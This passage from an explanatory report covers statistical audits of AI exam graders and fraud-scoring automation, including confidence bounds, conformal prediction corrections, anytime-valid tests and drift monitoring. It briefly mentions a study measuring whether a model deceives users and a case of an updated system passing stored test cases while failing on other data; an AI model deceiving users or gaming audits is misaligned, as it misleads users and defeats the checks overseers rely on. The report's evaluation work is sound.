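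The same formula, with m = 150, predicts the 150 unchecked marks in an exam of 200 answers. All figures below use a uniform prior.

| Right out of 50 | True accuracy below 90% | Next audit of 50 below 90% | The 150 unchecked marks below 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| 49 | 3.1% | 5.3% | 4.0% |
| 48 | 10% | 13% | 12% |
| 47 | 24% | 23% | 24% |
| 45 | 60% | 49% | 55% |

The school can use the table to find the target that matches the risk it accepts. If it accepts a 5% risk that true accuracy is below the floor, the grader must get 49 right, the same as under the one-error rule from a confidence bound. If it accepts a 5% risk of failing the next audit, the grader must get a perfect score, because the next audit's score also varies by chance, which adds to the uncertainty about the grader's true accuracy. A contract that penalizes failed audits therefore requires a wider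 margin than one that concerns only true accuracy.

### A promise on average can fail for a single calibration

A calculation from *conformal prediction* also uses beta distributions but needs no prior. In conformal prediction, a model gives a set of possible labels instead of a single one. For example, a grader could label an answer both "correct" and "incorrect" when its confidence in either label is low.

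To calibrate such a grader, the school takes 100 answers that people have marked. Each answer's score is one minus the probability that the grader assigned to the right label, so a high score means the grader was badly wrong. For a promise of 90%, the school sorts the scores and uses the 91st smallest as its threshold. For each new answer, the grader lists every label whose score is no higher than the threshold.

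The score of a new answer's right label is equally likely to have any rank among the 101 scores, so the label is on the list with probability 91/101, or 90.1%. But this is an average over many calibrations, and the school calibrates only once.

The share of future answers whose list contains the right label is the *coverage*. The ideal threshold would have exactly 90% of the scores for right labels below it, so each calibration answer has a 90% chance of scoring below it. The school's threshold is too low if 91 or more of its 100 calibration answers score below the ideal threshold, and the chance of that is 45% by the binomial formula. Coverage therefore falls below 90% in almost half of calibrations, even if it averages 90% across them.

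*Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues, 2025) derives the full distribution of the coverage. It replaces each score with the share of all possible scores below it, which makes the scores random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. The coverage is then the kth smallest of n such numbers, so it has a Beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k, regardless of the model or the data. In the paper's simulation with 100 calibration cases, about 46% of calibrations had a coverage below 90%, and about 10% had a coverage below 86%.

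Very small calibration samples make low coverage more likely. In *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) calibrated a model that recognises tissue types in images of the colon. With 10 calibration images, coverage was below 85% in 19% of calibrations, close to the 20% that the Beta distribution predicts. The problem disappeared with 200 images. They argue that the average guarantee is misleading in medicine because it assumes a new calibration before each round of use, whereas a hospital would calibrate once and then treat many patients.

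Snell and Griffiths (2025), in *Conformal Prediction as Bayesian Quadrature*, relate the two kinds of promise. They sort the calibration losses, add one worst-case loss, and give them random weights that add up to one. The usual conformal rule requires the average of this weighted sum to be within the limit, while their rule requires the sum itself to be within the limit with a chosen probability. For right-or-wrong marks and a 90% floor, the average rule allows four errors in 50, as SCOPE does. With a probability of 95%, their rule allows one, and the calculation is identical to the exact confidence bound.

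The bound cannot hold for every prior belief about a grader's accuracy, although the paper presents it as valid for any prior. Someone who started out certain that the grader was 85% accurate would still be certain after 49 right answers. In the pool where nine in ten graders are just under the floor, the risk after that result is 43%, but the bound gives 3.4%. The proof bases its weights only on chance variation in sampling, so it leaves out anything the school already knows about how accurate graders tend to be.

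### Zwart's correction

*Conformal Tradeoffs* (Zwart, 2026) uses the Beta distribution to calculate how much stricter the target has to be. Its Small-Sample Beta Correction starts from the coverage the user wants, the risk they accept, and the number of calibration cases. Here is the calculation for 90% coverage, a 10% accepted risk, and 100 calibration cases.

1. List the possible thresholds, from the largest calibration score down to the smallest. The kth smallest has a nominal coverage of k/101.
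2. For each threshold, use the Beta distribution with parameters k and 101 − k to calculate the chance that the actual coverage is below 90%.
3. Discard every threshold for which this chance is more than 10%.
4. Of those that remain, use the one with the lowest nominal coverage, since it produces the shortest lists.

The resulting threshold is the 95th smallest score, with a nominal coverage of 94.1%. It reduces the risk that the actual coverage is below 90% from 45.1% to 5.8%. The next threshold down would have a risk of 11.7%, which is above the 10% limit.

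This version suits a model that will be used indefinitely. For a limited number of future cases, Zwart replaces the Beta distribution with the Beta-Binomial in the second step, so that the risk includes luck in those cases too. For the next 100 cases, the ordinary threshold has a 40.7% chance of covering fewer than 90, and the corrected one has a 9.6% chance. (Zwart's formula for the minimum count gives 91 out of 100 instead of 90, although his table uses the right number. Anyone who copies the formula will get a rule that is a little too strict.)

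The two versions agree for 100 calibration cases but can differ for other numbers. With 200 calibration cases, the nominal coverage must be 92.5% for a model in unlimited use and 93.5% for a guarantee that covers the next 100 cases. The next table gives Zwart's results for the second kind of guarantee.

| Calibration cases | Corrected target | Actual coverage below 90% | Next 100 cases below 90% | Next 100 cases below 90%, without correction |
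|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 96.1% | 3.4% | 5% | 40% |
| 100 | 94.1% | 5.8% | 10% | 41% |
| 200 | 93.5% | 3.2% | 10% | 41% |
| 500 | 93.2% | 0.5% | 10% | 42% |

More calibration data narrows the margin but can't eliminate it, because the next 100 cases also vary by chance. Even if the school knew the coverage exactly, it would need coverage of about 92.9% to have only a 10% risk of falling below the floor on those cases.

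The calibration set also needs at least 22 cases, because with fewer, even the strictest threshold has more than a 10% risk of covering less than 90%. The same arithmetic gave 22 as the smallest perfect audit at this level of risk. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026), which is about predicting the states a system can reach, likewise uses the Beta distribution to calculate how many calibration cases are needed.

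Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues had proposed nearly the same correction a few months earlier, for models that stand in for slow engineering simulations. They choose a minimum coverage and a confidence level, then look for the loosest threshold that achieves both. In their main example, a 95% confidence level with 100 cases leads to a nominal coverage of 95.0% and a risk of 2.4%. Their target does not allow for chance variation in a limited number of future cases, and Zwart's main addition is to include it. They do recommend an exact confidence interval for coverage measured on a small test set.

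In both papers, stricter targets make a model less informative. Zwart tested his correction on data about whether chemicals are toxic, where each list could contain up to two labels. His correction raised the average number of labels per list from 1.41 to 1.54, while an older correction, based on a worst-case inequality, raised it to 1.78.

### Coverage is not accuracy

A list that contains both "correct" and "incorrect" always includes the right label but gives a student no information. Zwart's 94.1% is therefore not an accuracy target for a grader that gives single marks. Suppose a grader achieves 94% coverage by giving both labels on half of the answers. All of its misses are in the other half, so it marks only 88% of those answers correctly, which is below the school's floor.

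This also happens with real data. In one of Zwart's toxicity tests, the model gave a single label for 76.8% of the chemicals and both labels for the rest. The single label was wrong for 8.1% of all the chemicals, so coverage was about 92%, but only 89.5% of the single labels were right.

For this reason, Zwart adds a separate audit. Once the threshold is fixed, people label a second random sample, and the user counts how often the model gives a single label and how often that label is wrong. Each count follows a binomial distribution, so the user can calculate an exact confidence interval for each rate. Zwart uses the Beta-Binomial distribution as a planning estimate for a limited number of future cases.

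The calibration sample cannot also be used for the audit. If the threshold is the 95th smallest of 100 scores, exactly 95 of the calibration lists contain the right label, however good the model is. When a second sample is too expensive, Zwart recalculates the threshold 100 times, each time leaving out one case and testing the model on that case. He recommends this only for planning, because he has no guarantee for it.

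The separate audit matters most for the school. The Beta correction can help the school decide which answers to send to a teacher, but the accuracy floor applies to the marks that the grader gives alone, so those marks need their own audit and margin.

### The margin covers only the uncertainty in the calculation

All these calculations assume that future answers come from the same population as the audited ones. *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction* (2026) states that Snell and Griffiths' method applies only under this assumption, and Zwart calls changes in the data over time the most serious practical limitation of his own method. The OIML guide similarly assumes that a laboratory has already corrected for every known systematic error, such as a gauge that always reads too high, because a guard band for random error does not address these.

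Even modest differences in accuracy between exams can make a calculated margin too small. Suppose the school knows from long experience that its grader is 95% accurate on average. If the grader were equally accurate on every exam, its accuracy on the 150 unchecked marks would fall below the floor 0.4% of the time. Now suppose it is 92% accurate on half of the exams and 98% on the other half. The average is unchanged, but the risk rises to about 7%. Nearly all of that risk comes from the harder exams, where it is 15%.

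The school could include this variation in its prediction, but it can't estimate the variation from a single audit, however large. It would need results from several exams, and with only two or three, its estimate of how much exams differ would be very rough.

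## Renew the permission to work unchecked with fresh random audits

A margin that allows for differences between exams is still calculated from old audits. Some researchers therefore treat a passed audit as temporary permission for the grader to work alone. When that permission expires, people have to check a new random sample before the grader can continue.

One reason is that the grader may change. Schools often rent graders that run on a company's language model, and the company can replace the model. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 language models mark 977 Portuguese practice essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The models included five pairs of older and newer versions. The average mark differed between the two versions in every pair, with the newer version as much as 125 points higher or 133 points lower. One model became unavailable during the study.

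A grader's individual marks can also change while its overall accuracy stays the same. In *Temporal Stability and Few-Shot Prompting in Math Task Assessment* (2026), Google's Gemini classified the same 12 maths tasks before and after an update. It got seven right each time, but three right answers had become wrong and three wrong ones right. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared older and newer versions of models that score research proposals. Updating one model changed 59% of the proposals in its top 30%. That model gave 93% of proposals the same score, so tiny differences probably decided much of the ranking.

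The questions and the students change too, though this is often harmless. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, argue that a monitor should ignore such changes unless they raise the error rate by more than a set tolerance. Someone needs to mark recent answers to find out whether that has happened.

### Each new audit is another chance to pass by luck

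With 50 answers and one error allowed, a grader just under the 90% floor passes 3.4% of the time. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) gives a formula for what happens when a company keeps submitting new versions. If every version is bad and each passes with probability η, the chance that at least one of G versions passes is

1 − (1 − η)^G.

With η at 3.4%, it reaches 50% after 20 audits.

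The harm from wrongly passing a grader depends on how much unchecked work a pass allows. If a pass covers one exam, a grader that stays just under the accuracy floor works unchecked on about one exam in 30, however many audits there are. If the first pass ends the checking permanently, that grader will almost certainly end up working unchecked. Regular renewal therefore gives a bad grader more chances to pass, but limits how long each mistaken pass lasts.

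The audited answers also have to be new. The same paper describes an extreme case in which an updated system is right on every stored test case and wrong on all other data. A company that tunes its grader on a school's old audits could unintentionally cause a milder form of this problem.

The risk also rises when people keep adding to one sample and testing the total. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, calculated how much it rises. He had surveyed 40 cancer trials and found that in 33 of them researchers analysed the results while the trial was still running, mostly without an agreed rule for stopping.

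| Number of tests on the growing sample | Overall risk if each test allows 5% | Level for each test that keeps the overall risk at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 2.9% |
| 5 | 14% | 1.6% |
| 10 | 19% | 1.1% |
| 20 | 25% | 0.75% |

With no limit on the number of tests, the risk approaches 100%. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022) write in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* that statisticians have known this since at least the 1940s, and that one called it "sampling to a foregone conclusion". They also cite an anonymous survey of over 2,000 psychologists, 56% of whom admitted to looking at their results before deciding whether to collect more data.

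Pocock's correction uses the stricter level in the last column. His example is a lymphoma trial with five planned analyses. At the last one, the difference between the two treatments was significant at 5% but not at 1.6%, so he called it interesting but inconclusive. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026) uses the same method to test AI models. With five planned looks, the school's grader could pass after the first 50 answers only if it had made no errors.

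The drawback is that the school has to decide the number of looks in advance. If the teachers take a sixth look, the correction no longer holds.

### A test that allows any number of looks

*Anytime-valid* methods remove this restriction. They treat a test as a series of bets. The school starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets on each audited answer that the grader is more accurate than the floor. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for these bets. After each answer, the school multiplies its stake by the probability of that result at a chosen accuracy above the floor, divided by its probability at the floor.

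With a floor of 90% and a target of 95%, a right answer multiplies the stake by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.056. An error multiplies it by 0.05/0.10, which halves it. If the true accuracy is exactly 90%, the average multiplier is

0.90 × (0.95/0.90) + 0.10 × (0.05/0.10) = 1,

so the bet is fair. If the true accuracy is lower, the school loses on average. A theorem by Jean Ville from 1939 states that the chance of a fair or losing bet ever multiplying the stake by 20 is at most 1 in 20. The school can therefore look at the stake after every answer and pass the grader as soon as it reaches 20. A grader at or below the floor will pass at most 5% of the time, even if the audit never ends.

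A grader that makes no errors passes at the 56th answer, and one that gets only the 10th answer wrong passes at the 70th. The next table compares this test with a single audit of a planned size.

| Answers audited so far | Errors allowed in a single planned audit | Errors allowed when the school can stop at any time |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | cannot pass yet |
| 100 | 4 | 3 |
| 200 | 12 | 10 |

If the school can stop the audit at any time, it must allow one fewer error in 100 answers, or two fewer in 200, than in an audit of fixed length. But good graders can finish early. A grader with a true accuracy of 97% needs about 95 answers on average, and one at 95% needs about 180.

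The school has to choose the target before the audit, and a poor choice slows the test down. With a target of 95%, the stake tends to shrink for any grader below about 92.8%, so a grader at 91% may never pass even though it meets the floor. Using whichever accuracy best fits the data so far breaks the guarantee. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) reports a simulation in which a fair coin was tossed up to 500 times, stopping as soon as the evidence against fairness reached 20. The valid method wrongly rejected fairness in 4.2% of 10,000 runs, while a version that fitted the coin's bias to the tosses did so in 22.5%.

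Zhou and colleagues use these bets for a harder problem, in which the auditor chooses each case after seeing earlier results. They applied the method to a system that extracts social information, such as whether a patient has stable housing, from clinical notes. The system agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but only 58% in its worst category. An automated auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories. In simulations where the auditor knew the weak group from the start, 15 to 25 cases were enough to show that the system was failing.

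An audit of this kind can't replace the school's random sample. It tests whether any sizeable group of cases falls below a threshold, but because it deliberately searches for errors, it can't estimate overall accuracy. The grader may also pass because a weak auditor looked in the wrong places.

Choosing audit items at random matters more than the quality of any automated help. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) reports simulations in which people labelled a random 5% to 15% of items and LLM judges labelled the rest. The method's guarantee held even when the judges mostly made the same mistakes, because it depends on the human audits, and the judges' quality affects only how many human labels are needed.

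### Past accuracy can delay the alarm

An anytime-valid test can still be slow to detect a change if it pools new answers with old ones. Podkopaev and Ramdas note that when accuracy drifts, their method tracks the average error rate since monitoring began. Suppose a grader got 96% of its first 400 audited answers right and then dropped to 80%. Its running average would stay above the floor for another 240 audited answers, even without random variation.

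Their test also assumes that the model is fine and warns only once the data show otherwise. Without a warning, the grader may still be accurate, or the school may not have audited enough answers to tell. Renewing permission instead requires evidence that the grader is still accurate.

Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, distinguishes changes in the grader from changes in the answers by using a fixed set of items that people have already marked. The current grader re-marks some of these "anchors" at regular intervals. New students and questions can't affect the anchors, so a lasting shift in their marks must come from the grader. Li also tested the common practice of repeating an ordinary 5% significance test on recent anchor results after every new result. It raised a false alarm in 75% of runs on one dataset and 67% on another, compared with 3% for an anytime-valid test.

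Detecting small changes in a grader takes many anchors. When Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, Li's method detected the change in all 60 runs on the first dataset with 200 anchors and frequent re-marking, but in only four runs with 50 anchors and less frequent re-marking. In Sunkavalli's study, re-marking 20 essays was usually enough to detect four of the five version changes, but detecting the smallest, a shift of 19 points, took about 100 essays.

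Anchors take little work because people mark them only once. But they don't measure how well the grader handles this year's questions, and they go out of date if the marking standard changes. Fresh human marks are therefore still necessary, and the Texas Education Agency uses them to monitor its engine for as long as scoring continues.

### Deng's framework for fraud decisions

Deng (2026) develops this view most fully in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, which considers a company whose model gives every transaction a fraud score. The company can automatically approve low-scoring transactions and block high-scoring ones, and send the rest to analysts. The company sets a limit on the share of automatic approvals that turn out to be fraud, much as a 90% accuracy floor limits a grader to 10% errors.

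The newest transactions have no true labels yet, because customers take time to dispute payments and investigators take time to finish their work. Deng proves that old labels and current scores alone cannot guarantee anything useful about these transactions. The proof compares two possible worlds with identical records up to today. None of the transactions that the model is about to approve are fraudulent in the first world, and all of them are in the second. The company sees the same data in both worlds, so it makes the same decision, and any guarantee of an error rate below 100% is false in the second.

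The company therefore needs an assumption about how fast the error rate can change. Deng's framework requires it to declare a maximum rise per period and to add an allowance for the age of its evidence. It may automate a group of transactions only if

upper bound from the audits + maximum rise per period × average age of the audits ≤ error limit.

The audits must be a random sample, and the company must choose the allowance and the time window before it looks at the errors. Transactions that don't meet the condition go back to the analysts.

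The same rule would make the school's permission expire. After an audit with one error in 50, the upper bound on the grader's error rate is 9.1%. If the school assumes that the error rate can rise by at most half a percentage point a month, the upper bound reaches 10.1% after two months. That exceeds the 10% limit, so teachers go back to checking everything until the grader passes a new audit.

#### One decision, step by step

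Deng tested the framework on past transactions from public datasets and simulated the audits and delays. The results show how the calculation behaves, but they don't show how real analysts would work with it. The largest of the three main datasets, IEEE-CIS, contains online payments. For this dataset, Deng set the limit on fraud among automatic approvals at 2% and the delay before a label arrived at three days.

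On the first day of testing, one run had 6,643 audits for transactions with a score of at most 0.0373. They were 15 days old on average and contained 85 errors, or 1.28%. To get the upper bound, Deng uses the Chernoff formula in reverse. The bound is the error rate p at which

6,643 × D = ln(1/δ),

where D is the relative entropy between the measured error rate and p, and δ is the permitted risk for this one test. The framework divides an overall risk across all days, both automated actions and every candidate threshold. With an overall risk of 5%, the first day gets about 3%. Dividing that by two actions and 40 thresholds leaves a δ of 0.038%, and p comes out at 1.906%. The temporal allowance in this run was zero, so the total was below the 2% limit and the framework allowed automatic approval.

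A single test at the 5% level on the same audits would have given an upper bound of about 1.65%. The bound here is higher, at 1.906%, because it also accounts for searching over thresholds and deciding again every day.

The model then approved 2,777 of that day's 3,267 transactions. Analysts decided the other 490 and audited 308 of the approved ones, so they reviewed 798 transactions, or 24.4% of the total. Of the approved transactions, 41 (1.48%) later turned out to be fraudulent.

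The decision depended heavily on the allowance of zero, because the bound was only 0.094 percentage points below the limit. If the company had assumed that fraud could rise by 0.01 points a day, 15 days would have added 0.15 points, and the framework could not have approved the whole group. It would have used the highest score threshold that still met the condition, if there was one, and sent the transactions above it to the analysts.

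### How much work the audits save and create

Audits provide the evidence for automation, but they take up analysts' time. Deng counts both kinds of work together. The next table gives the results for IEEE-CIS with a three-day delay and no allowance for change. The last two columns follow from the total and the audit rate.

| Audit rate | Transactions that people review | Decided by people | Automated but audited |
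|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 27.0% | 23.2% | 3.8% |
| 10% | 23.2% | 14.7% | 8.5% |
| 20% | 29.5% | 11.9% | 17.6% |
| 30% | 37.6% | 10.9% | 26.7% |

Raising the audit rate from 5% to 10% saves work because the extra evidence lets the model approve many more transactions. Beyond 10%, the added audits take more time than they save. The best rate will differ for a school, which has far fewer answers and a looser error limit.

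The workload can also be much higher than average on some days. On ULB, a dataset of card payments, people reviewed 46% of transactions on average, but in the busiest 5% of periods they had to review all of them. A school that staffed for the average would sometimes be badly short of markers.

It is less clear that renewal made automation safer in these tests. Deng compared it with a policy that set its thresholds only once, from early audits. On IEEE-CIS, the fixed policy automated 81.9% of transactions and the renewed policy automated 84.4%. On ULB, the figures were 88.6% and 67.4%, respectively. Both policies kept their average error rates within the limits on all three datasets. Renewal is meant to protect against changes in the data, and the changes in these datasets were apparently too small to make it necessary.

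### Nobody knows the right allowance

The obvious objection to Deng's framework is that the result depends on a number nobody can measure. The next table shows the share of decisions the framework automated as the allowance grew. BAF is a separate dataset of synthetic bank account applications.

| Allowed rise per period, as a share of the error limit | IEEE-CIS (periods of one day) | BAF (periods of one month) |
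|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.4% | 99.3% |
| 0.5% | 71.1% | 99.3% |
| 1% | 53.0% | 99.3% |
| 2.5% | 5.4% | 99.3% |
| 5% | 0% | 99.3% |
| 10% | 0% | 99.2% |

For IEEE-CIS, an allowance of 2.5% of the limit means that fraud among approved transactions may rise by 0.05 percentage points a day. This allowance almost eliminated automation, because it adds up to more than a third of the error limit when audits are about 15 days old.

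Deng used BAF as a stress test, with a criterion set in advance. To pass, every run had to send all applications back to people at an allowance of 10%. None did, so the test failed. The evidence was only about a month old, and the bounds were so far below the limit that the allowance would have had to use up 71% to 91% of the limit before automation stopped. The failure shows that a single allowance can't serve as a cut-off everywhere, because the same percentage has a very different effect when the evidence is older or the bound is closer to the limit. It doesn't mean that the framework approved unsafe applications.

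Deng answers the objection by saying that the company must declare the allowance as a policy choice, as it does with the error limit. Past data can inform the choice but may not settle it. When Deng tried to derive an upper limit on change from earlier audits, the typical result was 8 to 16 times the error limit, because each period had too few audits. Running the calculation backwards gives the largest allowance at which a particular group of transactions still qualifies for automation. For the group in the decision above, this was about 0.006 percentage points a day, though a group with lower scores might tolerate more. Managers can then discuss whether they believe fraud will rise no faster than that.

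This makes the assumption visible, which is an improvement on most audit rules, which use an unstated allowance of zero. But a declared allowance can still be wrong. In a simulation, Deng tested groups of transactions whose error rate was slightly above the limit. With the correct allowance, the framework wrongly approved them at most 4% of the time. With half the correct allowance, that rose to as much as 61%, and with none, to nearly 100%. An allowance 50% too large almost eliminated these mistakes, but it also cut the approval rate for safe groups from 29.5% to 1.2%.

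A school is in a better position than a fraud department because it doesn't have to wait months to learn the correct answers. If a teacher marks a random 50 answers from each exam before the results go out, the evidence comes from the same exam as the unchecked marks, so the allowance for change is zero. The assumption about change matters only if the school wants to skip the audit on some exams.

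A monthly allowance also doesn't suit software updates, which can change a grader's marks overnight. After a shift like the 133 points that Sunkavalli measured, an audit from the day before is of little use. The school would do better to end the permission whenever the model changes, and to re-mark a set of anchors regularly in case the company doesn't announce a change.

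## Do the audited answers represent the ones nobody checks?

Every method so far uses marks that people have checked to judge marks they haven't. Schneider and colleagues' check relies on a link between difficult and easy answers, a confidence bound relies on random sampling, and a calculated margin relies on the next exam resembling the last. Regular renewal assumes the least, because each audit uses recent work. All of these methods also assume that the people marking the audit are right.

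### Random and selected answers

The better a grader's confidence measure works, the less the deferred answers resemble the ones the grader keeps. *Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs* tested a measure that combines the grader's own confidence with the length of the answer and how mixed the human marks were on similar answers. When the grader deferred the 40% of answers with the lowest confidence, its accuracy on the rest rose from 70% to about 90%, which implies it was right on only about 41% of the deferred answers. A teacher who marks only the deferred answers can measure the grader's accuracy on those but has to guess its accuracy on the rest.

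The relationship also differs between graders. In *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) sorted science answers by how hard they were to grade. On one dataset, five small open models were right on 2% to 17% of the hardest fifth. This result is partly circular because the researchers estimated difficulty from the mistakes of 17 such models. But as difficulty rose, accuracy fell much faster for some models than for others with similar overall scores, so two graders with the same shortfall on difficult answers can have different shortfalls on easy ones.

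A random sample of the automated marks avoids the guess. It can also be an uneven sample, if the school corrects for each answer's chance of selection. Suppose the grader marks 124 answers alone, 84 with high confidence and 40 with moderate confidence. The teacher picks one in four of the 84 at random, which is 21 answers, and one in two of the 40, which is 20. She finds that all 21 are right, and 16 of the 20. The plain average is 37 out of 41, or 90%. But each of the 21 stands for four answers and each of the 20 stands for two, so the estimate for all 124 is

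(21 × 4 + 16 × 2) / 124 = 116/124 = 93.5%.

The unweighted average understates the grader's accuracy because the teacher checked a larger share of the answers where she expected errors. Weighting can't correct the check that covered only difficult answers, because easy answers had no chance of selection and the sample contains none to weight.

The mix of cases matters in AI evaluation too. *ASSERT* (Fogliato, Palia and colleagues, 2026) tested whether GPT-5.5 deceives people in simulated conversations, using 120 test cases divided equally among four kinds of conversation. The model complied with the rules in 82% of cases overall, 77% when the user started from a false premise, and 87% in the kind of conversation where it did best. The 82% applies to an even mix, so a company whose users often start from false premises would need to reweight the results to match its own mix.

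### Fifty answers from five questions

The school's exam of 200 answers might consist of five questions answered by 40 students. Errors tend to cluster by question, and statisticians measure this clustering with the *intraclass correlation*, ρ. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) defines ρ as the share of total variance that comes from differences between groups (here, questions). If average accuracy is 95% and ρ is 0.1, accuracy on individual questions has a standard deviation of about seven percentage points.

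Take ten answers to one question, and let v be the variance of a single mark. If the marks were independent, the variance of the total would be 10v. Correlation adds ρv for each of the 90 ordered pairs, which brings the total to 19v, or 1.9 times as much. For groups of m answers, this factor is

1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

and statisticians call it the *design effect*. Fifty answers from five questions therefore carry about as much information as 50/1.9, or 26, independent answers.

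*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives the same factor for groups of ten, and warns that putting the smaller sample size into the binomial formula gives only a rough approximation. With 26 answers, the grader can make at most two errors, and the formula gives a 14% shortfall risk at a true accuracy of 0.95. A better method lets accuracy vary between questions according to a beta distribution. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) uses this method for a model's repeated judgments of the same item. For the school's audit, the beta method gives a risk of 9.4%.

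| True accuracy | Shortfall risk, 50 independent answers | Shortfall risk, ten answers to each of five questions (ρ = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 38% | 39% |
| 0.93 | 13.5% | 19% |
| 0.95 | 3.8% | 9.4% |
| 0.97 | 0.4% | 3.0% |

Clustering hardly changes the chance that a grader at the floor fails the audit, but it makes failure several times as likely for a grader well above the floor. It also weakens the protection for students. Under the rule that allows one error in 50, a grader just under the floor passes 3.4% of the time if the answers are independent and 9.6% with this clustering. The school would believe it had 95% confidence when it had about 90%.

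*GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, cites work showing that the need for this correction depends on how people drew the sample, not on correlation alone. It also depends on what the school wants to know. If the teacher draws 50 of the 200 answers at random and asks only about this exam, the hypergeometric formula holds however strongly the errors cluster, because it treats all 200 marks as fixed. The correction is necessary if she picks five questions from a longer exam, or if she wants to predict accuracy on new questions. It therefore affects the calculated margin and any confidence bound the school carries over from one exam to the next.

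The easiest remedy is to spread the audit over more questions. With two answers to each of 25 questions, the 50 answers give about as much information as 45 independent ones. Estimating ρ from the audit is much harder. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a standard error formula that accounts for the correlation within each group, but *GYROval* notes that such formulas understate the uncertainty when there are fewer than about 50 groups, so five questions are far too few.

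Large datasets have the same problem. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) analyzes 25,028 scored steps from AI reasoning on 500 questions. It estimates that these steps are worth about 812 independent observations for setting a threshold by one method, and about 1,300 by another. Clustering made little difference to the spread of results when the paper used the raw scores, two thirds of which are zero, so the size of the correction depends on what is being calculated.

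### From one exam to the next

Many tests of grading methods, including those by Schneider and colleagues and by Jung and colleagues, use random subsets of one dataset. Each subset has nearly the same mix of questions, students and markers, so these tests hide the differences between exams. In the earlier example, a grader is 92% accurate on half of all exams and 98% accurate on the other half. Its measured accuracy has a standard deviation of 1.8 percentage points across random draws of 150 marks from all the exams together. Across actual exams with 150 marks each, the standard deviation is 3.5 points, because the difference between exams no longer averages out. Meeting the target in 90% of random splits shows that a method's arithmetic works, but the method could still do much worse on a new exam.

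Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, measured these differences directly. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash marked 761 psychology assignments from three UK universities. The researchers tried 27 prompts for each model on a fifth of the assignments, then tested the best prompt on the rest. The table shows the results for a weighted average of the three models' marks.

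| University | Average error, in marks out of 100 | Same degree class as the human mark |
|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 5.2 | 63% |
| Nottingham | 5.2 | 53% |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 8.3 | 35% |

The mix of degree classes explains only 0.4 marks of the 3.1-mark gap between Manchester Metropolitan and Cambridge. The models gave assignments with human marks below 50 about 12 marks too many and first-class work about 12 too few, and Manchester Metropolitan had more work at these extremes. But even for work in the 60s, the average error was 5.4 marks at Manchester Metropolitan and 2.4 at Cambridge. The researchers can't tell from this study whether the rest of the gap comes from the assignments, the students' writing or the human markers. An audit at Cambridge would therefore have been a poor guide to the models' accuracy at Manchester Metropolitan, even after weighting by grade.

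The type of question can matter even more. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with human markers using rank correlation, where 1 means that the grader puts answers in the same order of quality as people do and 0 means no relationship. The average of the models' marks reached 0.89 for school and textbook questions with a correct solution in the prompt, 0.70 for university exam questions without solutions, and close to zero for short essays. The answers to the structured questions came from older AI models rather than students, so the researchers treat those results as an upper limit. The five human markers barely agreed with each other on the order of the essays (0.05), which partly explains the low essay result.

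A grader can mark answers too low on one topic and too high on another within the same subject. In *Beyond Score Accuracy* (2026), which covers 3,041 student answers, DeepSeek-V3.2 marked answers on software architecture 1.16 marks too low on average and answers on the programming framework Spring Boot 0.32 marks too high. Auditing a random sample from a test on one of these topics would give a misleading result for the other.

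Prompt wording adds further variation. The two computer science exams in *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* had 570 and 1,038 students. The researchers added a short preamble telling the grader to be harsh and to give no partial credit for code that fails to run properly. On the first exam, this moved 14 of 17 open models far from the human marks. On the second, it made ten models worse and seven better, because the seven had been too generous. With a neutral prompt, a model's error on one exam was unrelated to its error on the other (rank correlation −0.07).

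A more generous grading prompt can reduce a grader's average error but also weaken the correlation between its marks and human marks. *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* (Sapkota and Murshed, 2026) tested six model configurations on a discrete maths exam with about 28 students. A prompt that was more generous with partial credit reduced the average error of all six. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the average error in the exam total fell from 12.7 to 8.0 marks, but the correlation between its totals and the human totals fell from 0.58 to 0.34. With so few students, the correlations are very uncertain.

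These results weaken the calculated margin most, since it uses old audits to predict new exams. They also weaken the first step of Schneider and colleagues' check, which compares a new exam with the grader's past record. But some evidence supports reusing past results. In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 with a neutral prompt were closer to the average human mark on both exams than the two human markers were to each other. An average of two people's marks is easier to match than a single marker's, but these models were much steadier than the open models. Old audits are probably more useful for a strong model that marks similar questions against a good solution than for one that marks essays.

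### How well confidence identifies errors

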